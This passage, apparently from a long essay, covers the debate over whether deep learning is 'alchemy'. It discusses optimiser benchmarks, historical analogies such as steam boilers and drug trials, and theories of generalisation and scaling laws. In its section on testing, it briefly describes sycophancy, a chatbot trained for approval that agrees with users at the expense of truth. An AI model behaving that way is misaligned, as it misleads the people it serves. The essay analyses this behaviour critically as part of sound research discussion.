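Much of the difference came from weak baselines. Several earlier papers had copied AdamW's settings from OpenAI's GPT-3. For a model with 100 million parameters, correcting the step size alone made AdamW up to twice as fast. Sophia's developers had tuned AdamW's step size, but their software didn't fully shuffle the training text, which made the best step size look much smaller than it normally is. Nobody had reported the incomplete shuffling, just as nobody had listed the salt in John of Rupescissa's saltpetre.

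The gains that survived have a partial explanation. Muon and SOAP treat the weights of a layer as a matrix, while AdamW adjusts each weight separately. Muon changes each update so that it stretches every direction by about the same amount, which brings the update's condition number close to 1. This takes little compute and targets the slowness in Rahimi's example.

But Wen and colleagues couldn't explain why the advantage shrank as models grew. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon's lower loss no longer led to better scores on other tests. They extrapolated from 16 runs that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter would do slightly worse with Muon than with AdamW.

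*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) later reported that SOAP and Muon consistently beat AdamW in training larger models, with several billion parameters, on trillions of tokens. Those runs used different amounts of text and, in some cases, much larger batches, so they don't strictly refute the extrapolation. They do show that it is risky to judge a method for large models from results on small ones.

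Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, traced the shrinking gains to weight decay. Earlier theory had shown that, under weight decay, the size of a weight matrix settles at a level that depends only on the hyperparameters. Weight decay then controls how fast the matrix changes direction. Their method, Hyperball, directly fixes the size of the matrix and of each update. Muon trained 20–30% faster with Hyperball than with ordinary weight decay, on models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. A month later, *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* (2026) attributed the effect to larger effective steps early in training, and reproduced the behaviour of a Hyperball-style optimiser by changing only Muon's schedule of step sizes.

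Which optimiser is best also depends on what people measure. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) trained pairs of models from the same starting weights, one with Muon and the other with AdamW. Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs when both models saw the same data. Measured by training time, AdamW was ahead on language, because Muon's calculations took up more than half of the training time. A badly chosen setting also hurt Muon more than AdamW. In *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026), SOAP reached a loss of 2.791 on a model with 760 million parameters, compared with 2.806 for Muon and 2.847 for AdamW, but each step took 2.3 times as long as AdamW's. For fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) gave each optimiser its own range of step sizes and found almost no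 difference in loss between AdamW and Muon.

### What builders still can't predict

Practitioners now understand much that looked mysterious in 2017. They know why bad conditioning slows gradient descent and why normalising inputs helps, and they have a much better explanation of batch normalisation than its inventors gave. They also know how to check whether an improvement is real. In each case, the method was simple enough, or the experiment clean enough, for someone to isolate one cause.

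Practitioners are much worse at predicting which method will work best in a new setting. For example, Wen and colleagues ranked Muon above Mars, while Semenov and colleagues ranked Mars above Muon in another 2025 benchmark. Wen and colleagues think the main reason is that the two groups used different batch sizes, but they came to that explanation after seeing both sets of results.

Recht suggested that such predictions are hard because people adjust the design of a network until gradient descent or Adam can train it, so current networks suit those optimisers. A new optimiser that reduces the training error faster may then do worse on new data. If he is right, a theory of the optimiser alone won't be enough to predict its performance, which also depends on years of unrecorded choices about the networks.

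Mistaken explanations can also last long after someone has found the mistake. *Position* (2025) argues that machine-learning conferences have no robust process for correcting errors in the research they publish, and proposes a separate track for refutations and critiques.

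## Must a technology be understood before it is trusted?

In his reply to Rahimi's speech, LeCun accepted that practitioners can't explain many of their methods but saw no reason to complain about it. He argued that inventors have almost always built things before anyone had a theory of them. He added that machine-learning researchers once abandoned neural networks for over ten years because they lacked a theory, although the networks worked well in many situations. He concluded that the field should use what works and try to explain it along the way.

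He also argues that theory usually follows technology because theorists, left to themselves, study simple things and take on a complicated one only once it has become important in practice. In his view, complaining that builders are ahead of the theory is like blaming James Watt, who improved the steam engine, for not being Carnot or Helmholtz, who worked out much of the physics of heat and energy.

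LeCun's examples include the telescope, the steam engine, the aeroplane and the computer. The computer is a doubtful example because Alan Turing described the mathematics of a general-purpose computing machine in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic computer. The other three support LeCun better, though their builders knew more than he suggests.

### Telescopes, steam engines and aeroplanes

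The Dutch spectacle-maker Hans Lipperhey applied for a patent on the telescope in 1608. Craftsmen had been grinding lenses for about three centuries, and scholars had an older science of optics, much of it from the 11th-century mathematician Ibn al-Haytham. But nobody had published the exact law for how far light bends when it enters glass, or a proper explanation of why two lenses in line magnify. Johannes Kepler explained the magnification in 1611, using a rule that holds roughly for small angles. His analysis led him to a design with two convex lenses, which shows a wider patch of sky than Galileo's telescopes did.

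Later theory explained a flaw in telescopes but also led to a wrong conclusion about fixing it. Isaac Newton showed that glass bends different colours by different amounts, which puts coloured fringes around the image. He concluded that no combination of lenses could remove them and built a telescope with a mirror instead. Around 1730 an English amateur, Chester Moor Hall, combined two kinds of glass so that their fringes largely cancelled.

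Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 drew on seventeenth-century physics. Steam filled a cylinder, a spray of cold water condensed it, and the outside air pushed the piston into the partial vacuum. Half a century later, James Watt experimented on a small model of the engine and found that it wasted most of its steam reheating the cylinder after each spray. He condensed the steam in a separate vessel, which cut coal use by more than half. Neither inventor knew the most work a given amount of heat could do.

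Sadi Carnot answered this question in 1824 by showing that the limit depends only on the temperatures between which an engine runs. In modern terms, the largest share of heat that an engine can turn into work is 1 − T₂/T₁, where T₁ is the temperature of the steam and T₂ that of the condenser, both measured from absolute zero. For steam at 150 °C and a condenser at 40 °C, this is 1 − 313/423, or 26%. Engineers could have improved their engines by trial and error for centuries without learning that this limit existed or that hotter steam would raise it.

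The Wright brothers started from published tables, but their 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. They used their glider measurements to correct a constant in the standard lift formula from 0.005 to about 0.0033, which alone cut the predicted lift by a third. They also tested model wings in a small wind tunnel they had built and made new tables from the results. Their 1902 glider flew much as the new figures predicted, and they added an engine in 1903.

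The Wright brothers still had no theory for calculating the lift of a wing they hadn't measured. Mathematicians began to provide one in the same decade, and by 1918 the engineer Ludwig Prandtl could calculate the drag that comes with lift. For a given lift, speed and wing area, doubling the ratio of a wing's length to its width roughly halves that drag. The Wrights had found in their wind tunnel that long, narrow wings perform better, but Prandtl could calculate how much better, even for a wing nobody had built.

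LeCun is therefore right that useful machines often come before the theory that now explains them. But Watt and the Wrights made their advances through small, controlled experiments that isolated one cause at a time. Rahimi and Recht want machine learning to work this way, so Watt's example supports their position at least as well as LeCun's.

Economic historians have another reason to care about explanations. Conversable Economist's *A Nobel for the Economics of Technology* (2025) describes Joel Mokyr's distinction between knowing why something works and having instructions for making it work. According to Econlib, instructions alone can run into dead ends. James Hargreaves, for example, invented the spinning jenny by mechanical tinkering that wasn't based on any wider scientific principle. Deep learning hasn't stalled, though Mokyr's history suggests it should have by now if its builders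 were working from recipes alone.

### The years without neural networks

LeCun's other premise concerns the shape of the loss. A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, so gradient descent with a small enough step size can't get stuck above the lowest value. The loss of a neural network is not convex. A simple nonconvex curve, w⁴ − 2w² + 0.3w + 2, has two valleys. Starting from w = 2, gradient descent with small steps settles at about 0.96, where the loss is 1.29, and never reaches the lower valley near −1.04, where the loss is 0.69.

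LeCun says researchers turned to convex methods with proofs because nobody could guarantee that a neural network would avoid a poor local minimum. He also mentions "1957-style random feature methods", which sounds like a jab at the work that won Rahimi and Recht their award. He compares sticking to provable methods to looking for lost keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else.

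LeCun lived through this period, but on the losing side. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026), a philosophical paper by a researcher at Google DeepMind, describes the early results of neural networks as mixed and credits much of their later success to faster hardware and larger datasets. If so, more faith in neural networks in the 1990s might not have produced modern deep learning much sooner. The episode is still a fair warning against refusing to use a method until someone proves that it works, although Rahimi had not proposed that.

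People can also neglect good ideas because they care too much about results. In *Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering*, the machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár gives the example of generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and another tries to tell them from real ones. The first paper on them was very influential, but its pictures soon looked laughable. Huszár thought that reviewers in 2017 would have rejected it because the pictures weren't pretty enough.

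### What was left of the dispute

Rahimi replied within hours, in a softer tone. He denied that the problem was a lack of theory, writing that "Math for math's sake won't help", and agreed that alchemical approaches matter because they help people work faster and fix immediate problems. He wanted better teaching. LeCun had told him to work on the theory himself instead of complaining. Rahimi answered that a colleague had said much the same a year earlier, that a small group had found progress hard, and that the speech was a plea for help.

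The speech sounded harsher than Rahimi and Recht intended because Rahimi left out a line he had meant to say about batch normalisation: "But it works amazingly well in practice." According to Recht, Rahimi omitted it because of stage panic.

LeCun liked the idea of simple, general theorems, but Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) also quotes his doubt that there are simple theorems specific to neural networks, for the same reason that no simple formula describes how three bodies move under one another's gravity. Astronomers can still predict the orbits by calculating them in small steps, which is much faster than waiting for the planets to move. Neural networks offer no such shortcut, because calculating the training step by step is the training run itself. A useful theory would have to predict the outcome with much less computation. LeCun's doubt also doesn't address Rahimi's request for simple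 experiments.

Yiran Chen, an engineer at Duke University, said at the time that the two positions barely conflict, since a method can solve problems before anyone explains it and still need explaining. *A Reflection on Learning from Data* (Hammoudeh, Tedmori and Obeid, 2019) summarises a later lecture in which LeCun said something similar. He defended trial and error as a legitimate though inefficient way to do research, and insisted that deep learning needs a theory.

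In *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, the theoretical computer scientist Boaz Barak agrees that a strict demand for theory shouldn't hold back practical methods. But he argues that someone who wants to understand the terrain, and not just find the keys, can sensibly start where the light is good and work outward. He also compares cryptography before its modern theory to alchemy. For centuries, people thought the Vigenère cipher, which dates from that period, was unbreakable, until 19th-century codebreakers found a general method for breaking it.

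Huszár thought that LeCun was partly arguing against things Rahimi hadn't said. Huszár was happy to use a method without a theory, provided that people evaluated it rigorously and didn't ignore a theory once they had one. He had found a theoretical fault in scheduled sampling, a way of training a text generator partly on its own output. People answered that the method had won a competition, so it must be correct. Huszár replied that it is a problem if a method works for reasons other than those its inventors gave.

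Few people in the exchange opposed either tricks or theory, but they disagreed about how much a good benchmark score should count when nobody can explain it. LeCun never answered Rahimi's worry about using such methods in health care. LeCun's history is about how inventions come about, so it can't settle when people should rely on them.

### Steamboats and their boilers

Steam engines were useful long before they were safe. Their owners could predict a good deal from experience, such as how much wood a boat would burn on a familiar river. But a captain who had made the trip fifty times still had little evidence about what the boiler would do at a higher pressure, or during a long stop with the fires lit. Usefulness, predictability in familiar conditions, and safety in untried ones are separate achievements.

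Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, warns in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) that technology ahead of its science has always brought more accidents until the science caught up. Her example is high-pressure steam. Engineers quickly learned how steam acts in the cylinder and how strong the engine's materials were, but they knew little about how pressure builds up in a boiler or what corrosion does to it. Safety devices failed to solve the problem because their designers didn't understand what they were guarding against.

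On America's western rivers, the rate of steamboat boiler explosions was falling well before good scientific advice reached the boats. Figures in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) work out to 38 explosions per billion person-miles in 1825–29, 8 in 1848–52 and about 2 in 1853–60. Much of the early progress came from craftsmen who made many small improvements, so trial and error made boilers safer, though people died in the meantime.

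Most boiler explosions happened at or near docks. Crews kept the fires burning during stops to save time, but the pumps that fed water to the boiler ran off the main drive shaft and stopped when the boat did. The water level fell, and the exposed metal overheated and weakened. Practitioners knew that low water was associated with explosions, but not why. In the years before 1852, many boats got a separate pump that also worked at the dock.

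False explanations of boiler explosions were common. Some people thought that water in the boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen exploded. Others thought that water added to an overheated boiler would flash into steam and burst it. The Franklin Institute in Philadelphia tested these ideas in the 1830s with federal money. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* describes how the institute's researchers built a small glass boiler and found that adding water lowered the pressure. They also blew up boilers in a quarry, which showed that a slow rise in pressure could be as deadly as a sudden one.

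These were the sort of simple experiments that Rahimi asks for, and they had the teaching problem he describes. Apart from a version in the institute's own journal, only 500 copies of the report were printed, and few people on the rivers knew of it. Confusion about the causes continued until at least 1848. In 1849, the government printed 10,000 copies of a new report with long extracts from the old one.

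In 1852 Congress limited boilers' working pressure to 110 pounds per square inch and required inspectors to test each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure. Langlois and colleagues estimate that without the law there would have been about 0.0095 explosions per million person-miles in 1853. The actual rate was 0.0022. They attribute much of the reduction to the pressure test, but suspect that government research did more for safety overall. They couldn't test this because their statistics include no measure of research.

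The pressure test depends on some theory. A boiler that holds at 165 pounds will probably hold at 110, because pressure bursts boilers. An inspector who thought they burst because hydrogen exploded would have had no reason to trust the test. But knowledge of boilers couldn't prevent every accident. *Why programs fail and get hacked* (Yodaiken, 2005) quotes an account of an explosion at Greenwich in 1803, which happened after the boy trained to run the engine went off to catch eels and a labourer stopped it without releasing the safety valve.

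### What a drug trial can show

Doctors rely on many drugs that nobody fully understands. The US regulator approved lithium for mania in 1970, and researchers still disagree about how it works. The evidence for such drugs comes from randomised trials, which assign patients by chance to the drug or a dummy pill and compare the results. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a large enough difference in results is good evidence that the drug caused it, whatever the mechanism. This evidence is a sound basis for prescribing the drug to similar patients at a similar dose.

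A trial is much weaker evidence about rare harms. If a drug causes a serious reaction in one patient in 1,000, the probability that none of the 3,000 patients in a trial has the reaction is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A trial of 3,000 people with no such reactions therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one in 1,000. If ten million people later take the drug, as many as 10,000 could still have the reaction.

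The result also applies only to patients like those in the trial. An effective dose of lithium is close to a poisonous one, and dehydration or kidney disease can raise its level in the blood. Doctors know this because they understand how the body removes lithium, even though they can't explain how it steadies mood. This partial knowledge helps them recognize which patients differ from those in the trial in ways that matter, and they use regular blood tests to catch problems early.

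Understanding a mechanism can't replace a trial either. The designers of the painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, knew which enzyme to block and why blocking it should relieve pain with less harm to the stomach. The manufacturer withdrew the drug in 2004, after five years on sale, because a long trial had found nearly twice as many heart attacks, strokes and similar events among patients taking it as among those taking a placebo.

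### How far testing can stand in for understanding

Nguyen distinguishes three meanings of rigour in AI. Conceptual rigour is clarity about terms such as "intelligence". Epistemic rigour is scientific knowledge, which Nguyen judges by whether people can reproduce, predict and explain results. Operational rigour is the work of making systems perform reliably, through testing, monitoring and sound design. Aircraft engineers do this work within limits set by theory, and doctors do it with partial knowledge of the body. Nguyen argues that in AI, operational rigour often has to substitute for an understanding that nobody has.

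The substitution has worked well for building capable systems. Developers can test a network after every change and train it directly toward a better score, whereas doctors can't ethically try thousands of versions of a drug on patients. Nguyen thinks this cycle of testing and training lets AI improve quickly without a mature theory, which would explain why deep learning hasn't reached Mokyr's dead end. With symbolic AI, people could trace exactly what the programs did, but the programs performed poorly outside narrow settings.

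Testing can't substitute for understanding when the score no longer measures what people care about. Nguyen's example is sycophancy, in which a chatbot agrees with users at the expense of the truth. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, training for their approval can raise the score while making the answers worse. More tests of the same kind won't reveal the fault. Someone first has to distinguish approval from truth, which takes conceptual rigour.

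It also fails when developers can't tell whether the conditions of use resemble those of the test. The boiler inspectors knew that pressure mattered, and doctors know to ask about a patient's kidneys, but Nguyen points out that there is no universally robust way to tell when an input is unlike a network's training data. It is also often unclear whether a network's behaviour comes from single neurons, interactions between layers, the training data or a mixture of these. He thinks this, more than incomplete knowledge, is why people call deep learning alchemy and don't say the same of medicine.

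Nguyen considers testing least adequate for alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on the values of their designers or for the good of humanity. One successful test may be enough to show that a system can do something, but alignment also depends on what the system never does, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. By the same calculation as for drugs, developers would need about three million tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million, and the tests would have to be a fair sample of real use. People who want to misuse a system will look for cases the sample missed. Nguyen therefore argues that developers need to understand AI well enough to anticipate wrong objectives before they cause harm.

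## What the theory of deep learning explains and predicts

A theory of deep learning should explain why networks learn and generalise as well as they do, and let developers predict how a training run will turn out before they pay for it. Simon and colleagues want a theory that starts from the rules of training and makes numerical predictions that simple experiments can check. It should cover the training process, the network's internal representations and its final weights together, and spare developers much of their hyperparameter tuning. They also want its limits stated openly. They don't expect it to follow every weight, since a theory that detailed would be as complex as the network itself and of little use.

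No existing theory does all this, but several partial ones make accurate predictions. Researchers developed them after an older theory, which works well for simpler methods, failed on neural networks.

### Networks that memorised random labels

The older theory, statistical learning theory, limits how far the error on training examples can differ from the error on new examples from the same distribution. The limit depends on capacity, roughly how flexibly the available rules can fit arbitrary answers. In the simplest version, a learner chooses among N rules after seeing n examples. With 95% probability, the two error rates differ by at most √((ln N + 3.7)/2n) for every rule at once. With 10,000 examples, the limit is 1.4 percentage points for a single rule, the same as for a held-out test, and 2.3 points for a choice among a thousand rules.

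If a small image network has 1.65 million weights, each stored in 32 bits, there are about 2 to the power of 53 million possible networks. With 50,000 training pictures, the formula allows a gap of 1,900 percentage points, which guarantees nothing. But the number of weights is a crude measure of capacity. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, give the example of the curves y = sin(αx), which have one adjustable number but infinite capacity, because some α matches any pattern of yes-or-no answers on suitably chosen points. Conversely, gradient descent might reach only a small, simple part of what a large network could represent, in which case a better measure of capacity would rescue the theory.

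Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that this hope was mistaken. (Recht, who helped prepare the alchemy speech, was one of them.) They randomized the training labels of CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes such as cats and trucks, and trained standard networks with the same hyperparameters they had used for the true labels. The table gives their results for networks trained without any of the usual techniques for preventing overfitting.

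| Network | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain three-layer network | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

Random guessing would score 10% on the test pictures, so the networks had memorised the random labels and learned nothing useful about the classes. Training on them took only slightly longer than training on the true labels. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels from 1,000 categories.

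The network, its size and the training method were the same for the true and the random labels. An explanation based only on these would have to predict equally good generalisation in both cases, so it must be incomplete. Gradient descent can reach networks that memorise 50,000 arbitrary labels, so no valid bound based on that flexibility can rule out a gap of 90 percentage points between training and test accuracy.

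Zhang and colleagues also tested regularisation, which covers techniques such as weight decay that limit how closely a network fits accidental details. Adding weight decay and randomly cropped pictures raised the small Inception network's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%, a useful gain, but the network generalised well without either. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that even networks that memorise random labels pick up properties of the pictures themselves, which can help or hurt when researchers later train them on something else.

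### A preference for simple solutions

If many settings of the weights fit the training data perfectly, an inductive bias determines which one training finds. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that gradient descent has such a bias in linear models. Suppose a model has two weights and a single training example, which requires w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. Infinitely many pairs satisfy this, including (5, 0) and (1, 2). Every gradient step changes w₂ by twice as much as w₁, so training that starts from (0, 0) ends at (1, 2), the solution with the smallest sum of squares, even though the training objective doesn't penalize large weights.

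Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that a preference of this kind explains most of the puzzle and is not peculiar to neural networks. One of Wilson's examples is a polynomial with powers up to the 150th, trained with a penalty that grows with the power. It can fit pure noise exactly by using the high powers, but it fits a straight line to points that lie on one, because the penalty discourages high powers that the data don't require. A very flexible model can therefore still generalise when the data contain a pattern.

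Wilson also points to old mathematics that handles this case. If a fixed encoding describes a trained network in C bits, then with 95% probability the network's error on new examples exceeds its training error by at most √((0.69C + 2 ln C + 3)/2n), where n is the number of training examples. This bound depends on the length of that network's description rather than the size of the whole class of networks.

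If a network trained on the same 50,000 pictures could be compressed to 1,000 bits, its error on new pictures would be at most 8.4 percentage points above its training error. A network that has memorised random labels can't be compressed that far. Running it on the training pictures would recover all 50,000 labels, and each random choice among ten classes takes about 3.3 bits to record, so the network needs at least 166,000 bits. The bound is then over 100 points and guarantees nothing, which is correct because memorising random labels doesn't help to predict new ones. Real networks fall in between, and Wilson cites a guarantee that one with millions of weights makes at most 16.6% errors on CIFAR-10.

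Researchers differ on why training tends to produce simple solutions. Zhang and colleagues looked for the cause in gradient descent, but Wilson cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until a network fit the data, and these networks generalised about as well as those trained by gradient descent. Wilson argues that simple solutions take up far more of the space of possible weights, so almost any search will find one. Wilson says it is still an open question why larger networks seem to have a stronger bias towards simple solutions.

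Sterkenburg and colleagues think that the appeal to simplicity is incomplete. The length of a description depends on the language, and one could devise a code that gives the sensible network a long description and the memorising one a short description. Wilson's bound would still hold with that code, but it would be useless for the sensible network. The bound gives a good guarantee only when the data suit the code, and no theorem shows that photographs or English sentences must suit the codes people choose. Perhaps the world is simple in the relevant way, or perhaps people make their data simple by how they collect and sort them. Wilson says that real data tend to have short descriptions, but that finding about data also needs explaining.

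So Wilson is right that the random-label experiment doesn't overturn the mathematics of generalisation, and Sterkenburg and colleagues are right that the mathematics doesn't explain why networks succeed on the data people care about. All of these guarantees also assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the training data.

### Double descent

In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues showed that test error follows a pattern they named double descent. As a model grows, its test error falls and then rises, peaking when the model is just large enough to fit the training data perfectly. If the model keeps growing, the error falls again, often below its earlier minimum. The usual advice was to choose a medium-sized model, since a small one misses patterns and a large one fits noise, but this reasoning describes only the first fall and rise.

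A small example shows why the peak occurs where it does. Suppose the right answer is always 0, but noise has changed the one training answer to 1. The model has one weight, and its input in that example is 0.1. The only perfect fit is a weight of 10, so on a new case with an input of 1 the model is wrong by 10. Now add a second input, equal to 1 in the training example. Many pairs of weights now fit perfectly, and the smallest pair is about (0.10, 0.99). On a new case where both inputs are 1, the model is wrong by only 1.09, because the extra weight let it fit the same noise with much smaller weights.

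Wilson traces double descent back to work on simple models in 1989, and Belkin and colleagues also found it in methods other than neural networks. Sterkenburg and colleagues mention that the finding is disputed for some of those methods, because counting parameters differently gives the traditional U-shaped curve. In either case, double descent is a poor reason for calling deep learning mysterious.

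Wilson does think neural networks are unusual in other respects. They learn which inputs to treat as similar, so a network can represent photographs of two different faces turned at the same angle in similar ways, even though their pixels differ greatly. Researchers can also usually find a curve between the weights of two separately trained networks along which the training loss stays near zero. The picture of training loss as a landscape of isolated valleys, which put researchers off neural networks in the 1990s, is therefore quite misleading for large networks.

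### Deep linear networks

Theorists also study what happens during training, which bounds on the final error don't describe. To do this, they look for networks simple enough to solve exactly. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) analyzes deep linear networks, like the two-layer one in Rahimi's speech. Such a network can represent only what a single matrix can, but it learns very differently.

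They divided the task into modes, which are independent patterns linking inputs to outputs. In data about living things, one mode might be the difference between plants and animals, and another the difference between canaries and robins. Each mode has a strength s, which is greater if the pattern accounts for more of the data. In a two-layer network, the signal for one mode passes through a weight a and then a weight b. The product u = ab is how much of the mode the network has learned, and training should raise u to s.

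The loss for this mode is ½(s − ab)². Gradient descent with small steps changes a at the rate b(s − ab) and b at the rate a(s − ab). If a and b start equal, they stay equal, and the rate for their product is

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u),

where t counts passes through the data and τ is 1 divided by the step size. When u is tiny, the right-hand side is tiny too, so for a long time almost nothing happens. Then u climbs quickly and levels off at s. The loss of a whole network, with modes of many strengths, can therefore sit on a plateau, drop suddenly and sit on another, which is something practitioners often see.

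Solving the equation gives the time at which a mode is half learned, (τ/2s) × ln(s/u₀ − 1), where u₀ is the starting value. If u₀ is one millionth and τ is 1,000, a mode of strength 4 is half learned after about 1,900 passes and a mode of strength 1 after about 6,900, or 3.6 times as long. The ratio approaches 4 as the starting value shrinks, because the ratio of the two logarithms approaches 1. The stronger mode is learned first because the network has a second layer. In a network with one layer, the rate would be just s − u, and both modes would be half learned after about 690 passes.

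Saxe and colleagues got these solutions by assuming uncorrelated inputs and carefully chosen starting weights. They then checked the equation on artificial data with a tree-like structure. Its predictions closely matched learning in linear networks that started from small random weights, and reasonably approximated learning in a network with ordinary nonlinear neurons, which learned somewhat later than predicted. Saxe and colleagues warned that the agreement probably depends on the task. Simon and colleagues report that nonlinear networks often learn simple patterns before complicated ones, but that nobody has a general, solvable model of networks that are nonlinear in both their inputs and their weights.

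### Scaling laws

Large language models are far beyond exact solutions, but their average loss follows a simple rule. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (not counting those that encode the vocabulary). When neither data nor training time was the bottleneck, the loss on new text was close to

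L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076,

where N is the number of parameters. Making the model ten times larger multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or 0.84. For example, going from 100 million parameters to a billion lowers the predicted loss from 2.83 to 2.38. Since the loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, the typical probability given to the correct next token rises from about 6% to about 9%. Halving the loss would take a model about 9,000 times larger. The shape of the network hardly matters: one with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

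A rule like this is valuable to a company deciding whether to pay for a large training run, because the company can fit the curve to small runs and use it to predict the result of the large one. But the curve only summarizes measurements, and people can extrapolate it wrongly. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model about 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times as much data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found instead that data should grow in proportion to the model, so both should increase by a factor of about 3.2.

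Later versions of the law add a constant, which *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) describes as the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. If that constant is 1.7, a model with a loss of 2.4 can reduce it by at most 0.7. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that researchers usually measure these curves with the architecture and training data held fixed, and that different choices can change the fitted numbers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats a scaling law as a local description rather than a universal theorem.

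A large change in behaviour can also have little effect on the average loss. Suppose a certain skill affects one token in 10,000, and a model raises the probability it gives the right token from 1% to 90%. Its loss on that token drops by 4.5, but its average loss drops by only 0.00045, far too little to notice on the curve. So a developer may predict the next model's loss very well without knowing whether the model can do a particular sum or will help someone write a virus.

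Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on text unlike the training data, such as books and Wikipedia. The loss was higher by a roughly constant amount and fell at about the same pace. This is encouraging, but the results are averages over ordinary English prose, so they are weak evidence about what a model will do when a user gives it an unfamiliar task or tries to mislead it.

Nor does anyone fully know why the law has the form it has. Simon and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that no theory can reliably predict the exponents in advance across realistic settings. The best progress is by Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, who consider models limited only by their amount of training data. Their argument has three steps:

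1. The statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, in proportion to n^−β. In a sample of P tokens, chance produces false links of a size proportional to 1/√P. A model can make use of a link only if it stands out from these, so the furthest useful distance grows as P^(1/2β). If β were 1, a hundred times more text would let the model look ten times further back.
2. Seeing more of the preceding text makes the next token easier to predict, and the uncertainty that remains falls towards its floor in proportion to n^−γ.
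3. Putting the two together, the loss approaches its floor in proportion to P^(−γ/2β).

Cagnetta and colleagues measured β and γ for a collection of simple children's stories and for Wikipedia articles, and the predicted exponent closely matched the loss curves of small language models trained on each. They adjusted nothing in the formula to fit the curves. However, there are too many possible contexts to measure γ by counting words, so they estimated it from models they had already trained. The argument also assumes that a model quickly learns to use all the text within its reach, which they expect shallow networks not to do.

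Other work suggests that the explanation may not be so closely tied to language. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives a scaling law from the power law in word frequencies, where a few words are very common and most are rare, but does not explain the values of the exponents. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) finds similar curves for networks trained on random walks through a graph, where the data contain no obvious power law. If scaling laws can arise without a power law in the data, a derivation that assumes one can't fully explain them.

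### Tuning a large model on a small one

Developers can't practically try twenty step sizes on a model that takes months to train, so they would like to find the best one on a small model and reuse it on the large one. With the usual settings this fails, because the best step size falls as the network gets wider, with more neurons in each layer.

The reason is how a neuron adds up its inputs. At the start of training the weights are random, so their contributions partly cancel, and the total grows only as the square root of the number of inputs. But training changes the weights in a coordinated way, so the changes add up. Suppose a neuron has 256 inputs, all equal to 1, and one step of Adam moves each weight by 0.001 in the direction that raises the total. The total rises by 0.256. With 4,096 inputs it rises by about 4.1, which may be enough to make training fail. Dividing the step size by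 16 brings the change back to 0.256.

Maximal update parameterisation, which Greg Yang and colleagues developed, is a set of such corrections for every layer. It sets each step size and each starting scale to a constant multiplied by a power of the width. Yang and colleagues found the powers by analysing networks as the width goes to infinity. Every choice of powers that keeps the network's values from growing without bound and still lets it learn leads to one of two outcomes. In one, each weight moves so little that the neurons keep responding to the same random features as at the start, and the network amounts to a kernel method, the kind of model that Rahimi and Recht worked on in 2007. In the other, which maximal update parameterisation produces, the neurons go on learning new features however wide the network is.

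The prediction is easy to test. When Yang and colleagues trained language models of various widths on Wikipedia text, the best step size fell as width increased under the usual settings but stayed nearly constant under the new ones. In an interview with Imbue, a company that supports this research, Simon compares the method to testing a scale model of a bridge, which is informative only if the engineer knows how strength and weight change with size. Simon also says developers used the method a lot around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

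The rule for carrying a step size over from a small model to a larger one is the clearest case of theory saving practitioners some trial and error, though they still have to find its constant by experiment on the small model. Simon and colleagues note that the mathematics is exact only for infinitely wide networks and doesn't fully explain why the best step size settles so quickly at ordinary widths. Even if a step size carries over, a comparison between methods may not, as with Muon's shrinking lead over AdamW.

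### The edge of stability

Theory has also changed what people think the step size does. In the one-weight network y = wx with x = 2, the loss has a curvature of 8, and the step-size limit of 0.25 is 2 divided by that curvature. The same rule holds for any loss of the form ½cw², because each step multiplies w by 1 − ηc, where η is the step size and c is the curvature. With a step size of 0.1 and a curvature of 19, each step multiplies w by −0.9, so w alternates in sign and shrinks toward zero. If the curvature is 21, the factor is −1.1 and w grows with each step. The boundary is at a curvature of 20, which is 2/η.

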